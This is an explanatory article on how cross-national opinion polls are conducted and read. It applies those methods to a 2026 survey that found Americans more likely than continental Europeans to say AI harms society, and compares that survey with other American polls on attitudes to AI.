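# The 2026 survey finding that Americans are likelier than Europeans to say AI harms society

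## How polls compare opinion on AI between countries

In September 2026 the sociologist Tibor Dessewffy reported in Social Europe that half of Americans think AI is already affecting society for the worse. The share was 46 per cent in Britain and 35 per cent in continental Europe. The figures come from a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the pollster Mandate. The continental figure covers the seven European countries Mandate polled besides the United Kingdom.

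A gap between countries in a poll can come from differences in opinion, but also from how the pollster recruited respondents, how the questions were worded in each language, or how people in each country tend to answer questionnaires on any subject.

### Finding the people

A cross-national poll consists of national polls that use the same questionnaire. Each needs a sample, often of about a thousand adults, that resembles the country's whole population. The textbook method is a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) describe how their employer, the American research institute Pew, does this in the United States. Pew recruits people from randomly drawn residential addresses to take surveys regularly, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection.

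Commercial pollsters more often use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and select respondents to match the population by age and sex. This is quick and cheap, but nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be in the pool. People who volunteer for web surveys are also probably more comfortable with technology than other adults, which could skew the results of a poll about AI.

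A single survey can use different methods in different countries. Poushter and colleagues surveyed people in 25 countries, using telephone interviews in 13, including all the European ones, face-to-face interviews in ten, and panels in the United States and Australia. In a survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) questioned Americans through its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random. In most other countries it used ordinary online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web. Any difference between Americans and people in other countries in such data partly reflects the different kinds of sample.

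The interview method also affects who is recorded as having no opinion. On the telephone, people can say "I don't know" unprompted, but on a web form without that option, they can only choose an answer or skip the question. Pew Research Center (2026) groups web skips, telephone refusals and telephone "don't knows" as "no answer".

After the interviews, pollsters weight the responses to make the sample match the population. If under-35s make up 30 per cent of a country's adults but only 200 of the 1,000 people in the sample, the pollster counts each of them as 1.5 people and each older respondent as 0.875 to correct the age balance. A separate weight corrects for unequal chances of selection. For example, when an interviewer picks one adult per household, someone who lives alone is more likely to be picked than someone who lives with three other adults. Weighting corrects only for the traits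 that the pollster weights on. If the older women on a panel spend far more time online than other older women, giving them the correct total weight does not correct for that difference.

Translation is harder to check, and the term "AI" causes problems even before translation. The polling company Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that most of them took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup chose one that lists common uses and names particular tools, with different examples in each country. Answer labels also need to match across languages, because "agree" and "somewhat agree" are different steps on the scale.

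### Margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population. The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would normally move a percentage. For a share *p* among *n* people it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

where 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range hold in 95 samples out of 100. Say that 30 per cent of 1,000 people give some answer. Then 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.21, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00021, the square root of that is about 0.0145, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

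The gap between two countries has a larger margin of error than either country's figure, because chance affects both samples. If 30 per cent of 1,000 people in one country and 36 per cent of 1,000 in another give the same answer, the margins are 2.8 and 3.0 points, and the margin on the six-point gap is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or about 4.1. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of six points, but it could easily produce a gap of three.

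Weighting widens the margin of error because some people count for more than others, which reduces the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the age weights above, the effective sample size is 941 instead of 1,000, and the margin on a 30 per cent share grows from 2.8 to 2.9 points. Heavier weighting widens it further, to 3.7 points at an effective size of 600. The research group Epoch AI (2026) calculates the ranges around its American survey results in this way, but many published polls give only the simple formula.

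The formula is strictly valid only for probability samples and is a rough guide for online panels. For any poll, it leaves out errors from question wording or from who agrees to take part. In samples of a thousand or more, those errors are often a bigger concern than sampling error.

### One figure for several countries

A regional percentage needs a rule for combining countries, and the choice of rule can matter more than the margin of error. Take three invented countries:

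| Country | Adults | Share who say AI does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | 30% |
| B | 10 million | 46% |
| C | 10 million | 50% |

If each country counts equally, the regional figure is 42 per cent. Weighting countries by population makes A dominate and lowers the figure to 33.6 per cent. The median, which is the middle country's percentage when all are ranked, is 46 per cent. All three are correct, but the population-weighted figure is the share of the region's people who hold the view, while the other two describe a typical country.

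Pooling all respondents gives roughly the same result as weighting every country equally, because pollsters tend to interview similar numbers in large and small countries. The European Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, supplies a population weight for this reason. *Weights of survey data*, a guide from CESSDA, Europe's social science data archives, says this weight matters only when an analyst combines countries, not when comparing them. The European Commission weights the EU average in its Flash Eurobarometer polls by each country's population aged 15 and over, whereas Poushter and colleagues use medians. Dessewffy gives the 35 per cent figure for continental Europe without explaining how the countries were combined.

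### Four questions that headlines merge

"Americans are more negative about AI" could summarise the answers to at least four questions, and a person can answer some of them negatively and others positively without contradiction.

One kind of poll question is about whether AI harms society now. For example, a questionnaire reprinted in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) contains an item on the impact that recent digital technologies, including AI, "currently have on society". A respondent who is thinking of smartphones can answer that item too. Questions like this mix fact with evaluation. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review of decades of experiments, Kalton and Schuman (1982) warned that such perceptions often match the facts poorly. A country where more people see harm from AI has therefore not necessarily suffered more of it.

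Other pollsters ask about the future. In April 2026, YouGov asked Americans what the effects of AI on society "will be" (*AI poll results*, 2026). People do distinguish between AI's present and future effects. One Indian whom Gallup interviewed, for example, thought AI might improve in time but could already ruin lives.

Pollsters also ask about feelings. Poushter and colleagues asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The answer describes the respondent's own mood, which may have a narrow cause. One Briton interviewed by Gallup was not much worried personally but was worried about jobs for people starting their careers. When Gallup asked participants to choose between "hopeful" and "worried", they resisted, and one said she was 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. Lau and Nugroho report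 that Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions about each emotion.

With the last kind of question, pollsters ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Somebody who sees serious harm can still say yes. The survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) let Americans choose between saying that benefits outweigh risks and that risks outweigh benefits. A pollster can instead ask whether people agree with the single statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. This difference in wording matters a good deal, for reasons explained below.

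The four do not measure whether people use AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They treat the answer as a judgement on technological change and on the social order expected to govern it, separate from willingness to use a product. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, similarly distinguish between what people think about AI, what they feel about it and how they act.

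Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 34 per cent of people said that general driving standards had fallen, but only 27 per cent said so when the interviewer had first asked about young drivers. A poll that asks about AI's effect on society after ten questions on deepfakes and layoffs may therefore get different answers from one that opens with that question, even if the wording is identical.

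### What a middle option does

Suppose a pollster allows only two answers, and 60 per cent of people call AI's effects negative and 40 per cent positive. If the pollster then adds "neither positive nor negative" and two-fifths of each group choose it, the result is 36 per cent negative, 24 per cent positive and 40 per cent neutral. Although nobody has changed their mind, the negative share falls from a clear majority to just over a third, and the net score, the positive percentage minus the negative one, shrinks from −20 to −12.

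In that example the ratio of critics to supporters stays at three to two, but adding a neutral answer can also change the ratio. If the neutral answer draws 30 points from the negative side and 10 from the positive, each side ends up with 30 percent and the negative lean disappears.

Kalton and Schuman report that offering an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49 points in one series of experiments and by 10 to 20 in another. In the second series, the extra neutral answers came from the two sides in proportion to their size. In two of three comparable experiments in the first series, they came disproportionately from one side. The answer options on AI questions also vary. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's impact today mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive.

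Neutral answers are also hard to interpret. Some people have weighed the matter and found the two sides about equal. Others have no view, or lean slightly one way and would rather not work out which. *Middle alternatives revisited* examines "neither/nor" as a way of saying "I don't know". Where a pollster publishes neutral answers and "don't knows" separately, it helps to keep them apart, because a combined figure could describe either a thoughtful public or an uninterested one.

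### National habits of answering

Pollsters often distrust the absolute level of an answer but trust the difference between groups, assuming that a constant bias cancels out. That assumption is weakest for comparisons between countries, because people in different places use answer scales differently.

Researchers call these habits response styles. Some people tend to agree with any statement, others to choose the middle of the scale, and others to choose its ends. Harzing (2017) summarises her 2006 study of 26 countries in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* Northern and western Europeans agreed less and disagreed more, southern Europeans agreed more and disagreed less, and the French fell in between. Poles disagreed a lot and seldom chose the middle, so if many Poles give neutral answers about AI, response style is not the obvious explanation.

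Italians may agree with more survey statements because they approve of more things, or because they are in the habit of agreeing. To separate the two, van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles In Rating Scales*, compared answers to marketing surveys from Greece, Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom with national consumer statistics and with what respondents reported doing. Agreeing and extreme answers were more common in the Mediterranean countries, and the ratings did not match the behaviour. *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) found national patterns even in answers to factual questions, among 152,514 people in 22 countries. These resembled the patterns that earlier work had found in attitude questions.

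If people in one country pick the neutral answer more readily than people in another, a poll can show a false gap between the countries or hide a real one. For example, suppose 40 per cent of people in each country lean towards thinking that AI does harm. If one in ten of them picks the neutral answer in the first country and three in ten do in the second, the poll will show 36 per cent negative in the first and 28 per cent in the second. If the true share in the second country were 50 per cent instead, the poll would show 36 per cent against 35.

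In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed data from a 45-country study which had found that reported love rose with a country's development and then fell. When they allowed for differences between countries in people's tendency to choose extreme answers, the curve became so flat that they could no longer distinguish it from no relationship.

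How much national answering habits distort an AI poll depends on the form of the question. Americans are often cited as favouring the ends of a scale, but that hardly affects a headline figure that adds "very negative" to "somewhat negative". A habit of choosing the middle option does affect that figure directly. A tendency to agree matters most when the pollster reads out a statement and asks whether people agree with it. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman recount, 59.6 per cent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2 per cent of a matching group disagreed when the statement was reversed to put more blame on social conditions. The same tendency should inflate agreement with "AI has more benefits than drawbacks" everywhere, and more so in Spain or Italy than in Germany or Britain. It would create little difference between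 Britain and Germany, which Van Herk and colleagues place in the same low-agreeing group.

Few remedies for these habits suit an opinion poll. Asking people to rank items by preference removes the habits altogether, according to Harzing, while lengthening the scale from five points to seven only reduces the tendency to choose the middle or the ends. Statistical corrections generally need many questions per person to estimate each country's habits, but a headline about AI usually rests on one. The practical substitute is to check whether the same countries come out more negative when other pollsters change the wording, the middle option and the sampling method.

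## The Mandate survey of nine countries

Dessewffy's English account of the survey, a short opinion article in Social Europe, gives the main percentages and his interpretation, but hardly any detail on how Mandate obtained the figures. Some of the missing details could change the meaning of the headline result a good deal.

### Who ran the survey

Dessewffy calls Mandate a global pollster. It is also known as Mandate Research, and Imogen Learmonth leads its programme on cross-country trends in opinion and voting, according to her Green European Journal profile. Her April 2026 article in the same journal, *Polanski, Mamdani, and the Others*, describes some of Mandate's earlier work. In August 2025 Mandate surveyed voters in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The questions she reports were mostly about the cost of living, and Mandate also tested responses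 to competing political messages. It ran another cross-country survey in March 2026. Learmonth mentions no questions about AI in either survey, so it is unclear whether Dessewffy used the March one.

Dessewffy is an associate professor at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, where he heads the Digital Sociology Research Centre. He also sits on the council of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, according to Social Europe's author page *Tibor Dessewffy*. ELTE's page *Digital Sociology Research Centre* names three business partners, none of which is Mandate. Dessewffy does not say in the English article whether he helped design the survey or only analysed the results.

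He and Soma Füxreiter published a fuller summary in Hungarian on the centre's website on 5 August 2026, five weeks before the English article, so Mandate must have finished interviewing by early August. The English article omits the fieldwork dates and the name of the survey's funder. The funder matters because clients often have a say in what a pollster asks.

Both writers have political aims. Learmonth used the August 2025 data to argue that left-wing parties could win voters by campaigning on prices and against billionaires. Dessewffy ends his article with advice to European progressives. His aims may have influenced which percentages he reported, but they are no reason to think the percentages are wrong. The English article gives about a dozen percentages from the nine-country survey.

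### What people answered

These are the results that Dessewffy reports by country or region:

| Answer | United States | Britain | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on society are already negative | 50% | 46% | 35% |
| Uses an AI chatbot every week | 47% | 37% | 65% in Spain |
| A data centre next door would be bad news | 63% | not given | about 21% to 32% |
| Neutral or "don't know" about AI's merits | not given | not given | 45% in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland, 41% in Germany |

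The range for data centres comes from Dessewffy's remark that the figure in European countries is between a third and half of the American figure. He does not make clear whether "European countries" includes Britain.

He also reports that among progressive voters in the United States and Britain, majorities of up to 57 per cent see AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers dominate among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. Men are more positive about AI than women in all nine countries, but he does not give the size of the gap.

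The table is missing two important sets of figures. Dessewffy gives the negative share for the continental countries only as a combined 35 per cent. He also does not give the neutral share for Americans or Britons, which readers would need to compare how opinion divides on the two sides of the Atlantic.

The English article does not include the questionnaire either, which matters because the meaning of "already" depends on the answers offered. Mandate may have asked only whether AI's effects on society are positive or negative today. Or it may have offered answers with different dates, such as "already negative" and "not yet negative, but will be". In that case, the 35 per cent would leave out continental Europeans who expect harm later, and the survey would reflect differences over when AI does harm as much as whether it does. The article also omits the number of steps on the scale and the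 exact wording of any neutral answer.

### Could the gap be chance?

Dessewffy does not report how many people Mandate interviewed in each country. Dividing 14,000 equally among nine countries gives about 1,550 each, and so about 10,850 in the seven continental countries together. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on the American figure would be

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,550) = 2.49 percentage points

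and on the continental figure

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 10,850) = 0.90 percentage points.

The margin of error on the 15-point gap between them is √(2.49² + 0.90²), or about 2.6 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap. Nor does it explain the 11-point gap between Britain and continental Europe, which has nearly the same margin.

The four-point gap between Americans and Britons is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single country's sample. Its margin of error is about 3.5 points even under these ideal conditions. If weighting reduced each sample's effective size to 60 per cent of the number interviewed, the margin would grow to 4.5 points, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. The margin on the gap between Americans and continental Europeans would grow only to 3.4 points.

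Unequal national samples would not change much. If Mandate interviewed only 1,000 Americans, the margin on the 15-point gap would be about 3.2 points.

Errors from recruitment are harder to quantify, since Dessewffy does not describe how Mandate found its respondents. If it used online panels, its samples may contain too many AI users, and 65 per cent of Spaniards using a chatbot every week is a high figure. As a hypothetical example, if 30 per cent of weekly users and 45 per cent of everyone else call AI's effects negative, the negative share is about 35 per cent in a sample with 65 per cent weekly users. In a population with only 45 per cent weekly users, it is about 38 per cent, so the sample would understate negative opinion by three points. If the real figures are similar, a surplus of AI users on the continental panels could account for only a small part of the gap, especially as the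 American panel would probably have the same surplus.

### What the 35 per cent covers

Dessewffy names six of the seven continental countries: Germany, France, Poland, Italy, Hungary and Spain. A reasonable guess for the seventh is Romania or Sweden, because Mandate's August 2025 survey covered both, along with all of the named countries except Hungary. The answer hardly affects the combined figure, since if each country counts equally, one country's result would have to change by 14 points to move the average by two.

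The undisclosed method of combining the countries matters a little more. Germany, France and Italy have roughly two-thirds of the people in these seven countries, assuming the seventh is Romania or Sweden. If, for example, 40 per cent of people in each of those three called AI's effects negative, and about 31 per cent did in each of the other four, counting every country equally would give 35 per cent and weighting them by population would give 37. The American figure would still be well above both.

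A combined figure can also hide large differences between countries. If 35 per cent is the simple average, one country could have reached Britain's 46 per cent while the other six averaged 33. If it is the median, three of the seven could be at or above the British level. The survey as Dessewffy reports it therefore supports a statement about continental Europe as a whole, but does not establish that Italians or the French, for example, are less negative than Britons.

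### Counting only people with a view

The neutral answers affect the comparison more than anything in the sampling does. In the five countries for which Dessewffy gives a figure, between 41 and 45 per cent of people were neutral or did not know what to think of AI's merits. If the share for continental Europe is 43 per cent, the middle of that range, and 35 per cent are negative, the remaining 22 per cent are positive. Among the 57 per cent who have a view, 61 per cent are then negative.

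The neutral share for the United States has to be assumed. If it is 25 per cent, then 75 per cent have a view, and 67 per cent of that group are negative. The gap among people with a view would then be five or six points instead of 15. The positive share would be 25 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in continental Europe, so continental Europeans would be less negative than Americans but no more positive.

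The result is sensitive to the assumed American share:

| Assumed share of Americans who are neutral or don't know | Positive | Negative, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 56% |
| 19% | 31% | 62% |
| 25% | 25% | 67% |
| 35% | 15% | 77% |

The comparable continental figure for the last column is 61 per cent. If fewer than about 19 per cent of Americans are neutral, Americans with a view are no more negative than continental Europeans with a view. If 35 per cent are neutral, the gap is about as wide as in the headline.

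This calculation is an illustration, not a finding, partly because the American share is assumed. The 35 per cent and the 43 per cent may also come from different questions, since Dessewffy describes one as about AI's effects on society and the other as about its merits. Somebody can believe that AI has done harm so far and still be undecided about its merits. If the questions were different, subtracting one percentage from the other makes no sense. The 43 per cent also leaves out Spain and the unnamed country. If only 30 per cent of people in those two were neutral or undecided, the average for all seven would be about 40 per cent, and the negative share among continental Europeans with a view would be 58 per cent instead of 61.

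Still, the exercise shows why the 15-point gap should not be read as a gap between pessimists and optimists. Dessewffy makes this point too, contrasting publics that have formed a view with those that have not.

### Has Europe made up its mind?

The data support only half of that contrast. Large numbers of people in five continental countries gave a neutral answer or none. But the claim that Americans and Britons have already decided cannot be checked without their neutral shares, which the English article does not give. Half of Americans were negative, but a third or more could still be neutral. When Ipsos offered Americans a "mixed" answer, most of them chose it.

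Dessewffy goes further and says that Europe has "a window before its publics make up their minds". This prediction assumes that people who gave a neutral answer will later take a firmer view. But some of them may have already concluded that AI does about as much good as harm, and Dessewffy's combined figures do not separate them from the "don't knows".

He also calls AI an issue of low salience but high intensity, meaning that few voters rank it among their top concerns but those who care about it care a lot. He gives no figures for either claim. There is some indirect support for the first in Mandate's August 2025 survey, reported by the Green European Journal. Only 16 per cent of European voters counted global leadership in technology among their priorities for a successful economy, while 34 per cent chose an economy that can fund good public services. Their main concern was the cost of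 living. High intensity is harder to reconcile with the nine-country survey, at least in the countries where more than four in ten people took no side.

The August survey also suggests that general contentment is probably not why the negative share on AI is as low as 35 per cent on the continent. Half of the voters in the eight European countries thought their own country was moving in the wrong direction, and in France this share had risen by eight points in three months. Seven of those eight countries are on the continent, and at least five of them are also in the AI survey.

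### Geography and ideology

Dessewffy's other main claim is that the divide over AI is geographical, not ideological. His evidence is that progressive voters surveyed in the United States and Britain are often hostile to AI, while those in Hungary, Poland and Spain are not. He therefore calls left-wing hostility to AI an Anglo-American product.

The evidence for the continental half of this claim is thin. It covers only three of the seven countries and leaves out Germany, France and Italy. "Positive and neutral answers dominate" is also a weak test. It could describe any group in which fewer than half are negative, including the British public as a whole, 54 per cent of whom did not call AI's effects negative. Progressives in Spain or Poland could be much more negative than their compatriots and still meet it.

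Showing that geography matters more than ideology would require comparing the gap between countries with the gap between political camps inside each country. Dessewffy does not give the answers of conservative or centrist voters, but a rough calculation is possible if we assume that progressives make up a third of the sample in both English-speaking countries. His higher figure for progressives is 57 per cent, but he does not say which of the two countries it belongs to. If it belongs to the United States, everyone else there must average 46.5 per cent to produce the national 50, and progressives are 10.5 points more negative than other Americans. If it belongs to Britain, everyone else there averages 40.5 per cent and the gap is 16.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the United States and continental Europe.

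The published figures are consistent with ideology mattering about as much as geography, at least in the country with the 57 per cent figure. They support the narrower claim that left-wing voters in at least one English-speaking country are clearly more negative about AI than the average continental European. Dessewffy found no negative majority among left-wing voters in three continental countries.

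### The reasons he offers

Dessewffy gives three main reasons for the divide. Americans have data centres nearby and dislike them. The job losses that people attribute to AI have not yet begun in Europe, and English-speaking publics use AI less, which he takes as a sign of scepticism. He cites survey figures on data centres and AI use, but the point about job losses is his own description of the labour market.

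Even with figures, the cause of a difference between countries has to be inferred. Americans are more hostile than Europeans to a data centre next door and more negative about AI's effects, but the United States also differs from Europe in many other ways. It would help to know whether the Americans who object to data centres are the same ones who say that AI harms society. Mandate's data should show this, because the same people presumably answered both questions, but Dessewffy does not report it.

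Chatbot use is ten points lower in Britain than in the United States, yet slightly fewer Britons than Americans call AI's effects negative. If low use reflected only scepticism, Britons should be the more negative. Low use could also shape opinion, since people who seldom use AI may judge it mainly by what they read about it. Dessewffy considers a similar explanation but rejects it, arguing that AI already dominates British and American media and politics. But people don't learn from heavy coverage whether a chatbot would be useful at work, even though it makes them aware of AI.

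Dessewffy is more cautious about the difference between men and women. He suggests that women may be less positive partly because deepfakes, non-consensual pornography and harassment mostly affect them. He mentions no survey question on deepfakes or harassment, so this explanation rests on what is known about the victims rather than on women's answers. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries. If the two groups did not differ at all, that would happen only about once in 500 such surveys, so the direction of the difference looks solid even without percentages. But with some 775 men and 775 women per country, a gap of less than about five points in any one country could be chance.

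He concludes that people want rules for AI rather than a ban. He says English-speaking publics want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they are still judging. He gives no percentage for either demand in the English article.

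## American polls that ask the question differently

Mandate's figure of 50 per cent for Americans comes from a single question whose answer options are unknown. Other pollsters asked Americans similar questions in 2026 with different wording and answer options. Their results show how much that figure could depend on how the question is asked.

### Five surveys with random samples

The economist Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five such surveys for the website Our World in Data. He left out polls from online panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 per cent did. This rule would also exclude Mandate's survey if Mandate used a panel that anyone can join.

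Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which interviewers called randomly generated telephone numbers. The other four pollsters used panels whose members they or their suppliers had recruited at random, mostly by post. Their results are in Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which covers a poll that Ipsos (2026) ran for ABC News and the Washington Post.

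| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June; 3,488 | How the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | More concerned than excited: 52% | Equally concerned and excited: 37% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May; 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm: 39% | Equal amounts: 52% | More good: 9% |
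| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July; 1,320 | What AI's impact "on the U.S. will be" over the next ten years | Very or somewhat negative: 39% | Equal: 35% | Very or somewhat positive: 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March; 1,397 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life" | More harm: 55% | Not offered | More good: 34% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Bad: 57% | None reported | Good: 42% |

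Another 11 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, and 8 per cent of Annenberg's were not sure.

Negative answers lead positive ones in all five surveys, by 15 to 43 points. The positive share varies more, ranging from 9 to 42 per cent, while the negative share ranges from 39 to 57 per cent.

### Why the positive share moves more

Part of the reason is that Pew, Gallup and Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which between 35 and 52 per cent of people chose. Those people do not seem to have come proportionally from the two sides. Among respondents who took a side, 81 per cent were negative in Gallup's survey, compared with only 58 per cent in Ipsos' October poll.

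The strength of people's opinions helps to explain this. In the Ipsos poll, 17 per cent of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and only 2 per cent called it extremely good. A further 40 per cent on each side held milder views, so the whole negative lead comes from people with extreme views. People with milder views are presumably the most likely to choose a neutral answer. If 52 per cent of the sample, the same share as in the middle in Gallup's survey, moved there in equal numbers from the two mild groups, 31 per cent would remain negative and 16 per cent positive. The negative lead would grow from about four to three to about two to one.

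Gallup's actual result, 39 to 9, is even more lopsided. Mild supporters of AI may be more likely than mild critics to choose "equal amounts". But the two polls were five months apart and used different wording, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment would.

Better evidence comes from the polling company Civiqs (2025), which asked Americans two questions in the same study. When asked whether AI is generally a good or a bad thing, 44 per cent said bad and 35 per cent said good. When asked about its overall impact on the world, 49 per cent said negative and 18 per cent said positive. Changing the question raised the negative share by five points and lowered the positive share by 17.

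People may also be thinking of different uses of AI when they answer. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries. In the summer, only 6 per cent expected a positive impact on personal privacy and data security. Somebody who holds both opinions could reasonably choose "equal" when asked about AI in general, but would have to decide which matters more if offered only two answers.

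Americans also tend to be more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In the October Ipsos poll, 50 per cent said AI is good for them personally, eight points more than the share who said it is good for society. The difference was 13 points in a Fox News survey of voters (Balara 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*). Quinnipiac asked about daily life, which should have produced more positive answers, but 55 per cent still expected AI to do more harm than good.

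Polls that ask nearly the same question with nearly the same options get closely matching results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey that asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. Forty per cent of respondents expected a negative impact, 16 per cent a positive one and 31 per cent an equal mixture, while 13 per cent were not sure. Each figure is within five points of Annenberg's summer result, and the negative shares differ by one point.

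Roser's title is too strong, though, because in some American polls negative answers do not outnumber positive ones. In January 2026, 66 per cent of the public told Just Capital (2026), an organisation that studies corporate behaviour, that they expected AI to be a net positive rather than a net negative for society within five years. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2025), 41 per cent said AI "programs like ChatGPT" are good for America, 40 per cent said bad and 14 per cent said neither. Naming a product that many people find useful may have raised the positive share, but the share who said "bad" had still risen from 28 per cent five months earlier.

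### Pew's June survey and the trend since 2021

Pew's question has the longest record of the five, and Poushter and colleagues used it internationally. In June 2026, half of the sample saw "more excited than concerned" first and the other half saw "more concerned than excited" first, which balances out any advantage of being listed first. The neutral answer was always last. The margin of error was 1.8 points.

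Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, and 35 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat excited about AI while 80 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of people were both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other or choose "equally", so the 9 per cent who were more excited than concerned do not include everyone who is excited about AI.

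Concern has risen a good deal since Pew Research Center first asked about it in November 2021. The first three columns of figures below cover all adults. The age breakdown comes from Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
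| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and August 2023. A change of wording does not explain it. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. Pew had dropped both by the 2022 survey, and concern was almost the same.

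The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among those under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in 2021. By 2026, 55 per cent of them were more concerned than excited, second only to people aged 65 and over, at 59 per cent. Gallup found a similar change among under-30s, with the share who say AI does more harm than good rising from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

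Polls differ on whether Americans overall became more negative about AI in the past year. Quinnipiac's "more harm" share rose from 44 to 55 per cent between April 2025 and March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. Gallup's rose from 31 to 39 per cent, returning to about its 2023 level of 40. Pew's two-point rise could be chance. Annenberg's negative share went from 42 to 39 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026, a change that is also within the margin of error.

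Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, four months apart, so its researchers could check whether individuals had changed their answers. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean the first answer did not help predict the second. Many people therefore changed their answers, even though the national figure hardly moved.

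Americans agree more about AI's effect on jobs than about its overall effect. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Another 5 per cent expected more jobs, 10 per cent expected little difference and 14 per cent were not sure. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent expected job losses over ten years, and in Quinnipiac's, which set no time limit, 70 per cent did. These results vary less than those on AI's overall effect, perhaps because people find it easier to predict one effect than to add up many. They also show that many Americans expect job losses without calling AI's overall effect negative.

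### Present harm and future catastrophe

The September 2026 polls came amid alarming news about AI. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, paraphrases the main question as whether AI is having a negative or a positive impact on society. Thirty-nine per cent said negative and 11 per cent said positive. The negative share was up from 36 per cent in August and was the highest since the two organisations began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which puts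 the margin on the change at about four, so the increase could be chance. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had followed a month of dire warnings about AI at least in part, but the warnings had no clear effect on how Americans judged AI's impact so far.

Lange writes that everyone else was unsure or did not answer, which is probably a misreading of the results. Both Reuters percentages are within four points of those in Ipsos' own account of American attitudes, in which most people called AI's impact mixed. The question was probably the same, and if so, most of the remaining half chose a neutral answer.

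The Politico poll was about a different question, whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore, about two-thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance of this. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the figure as 63 per cent. Landymore also reports that 17 per cent were "almost certain" of the danger and 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. He paraphrases the question, and his headline overstates the results, since a person can think a disaster moderately likely without being terrified of it.

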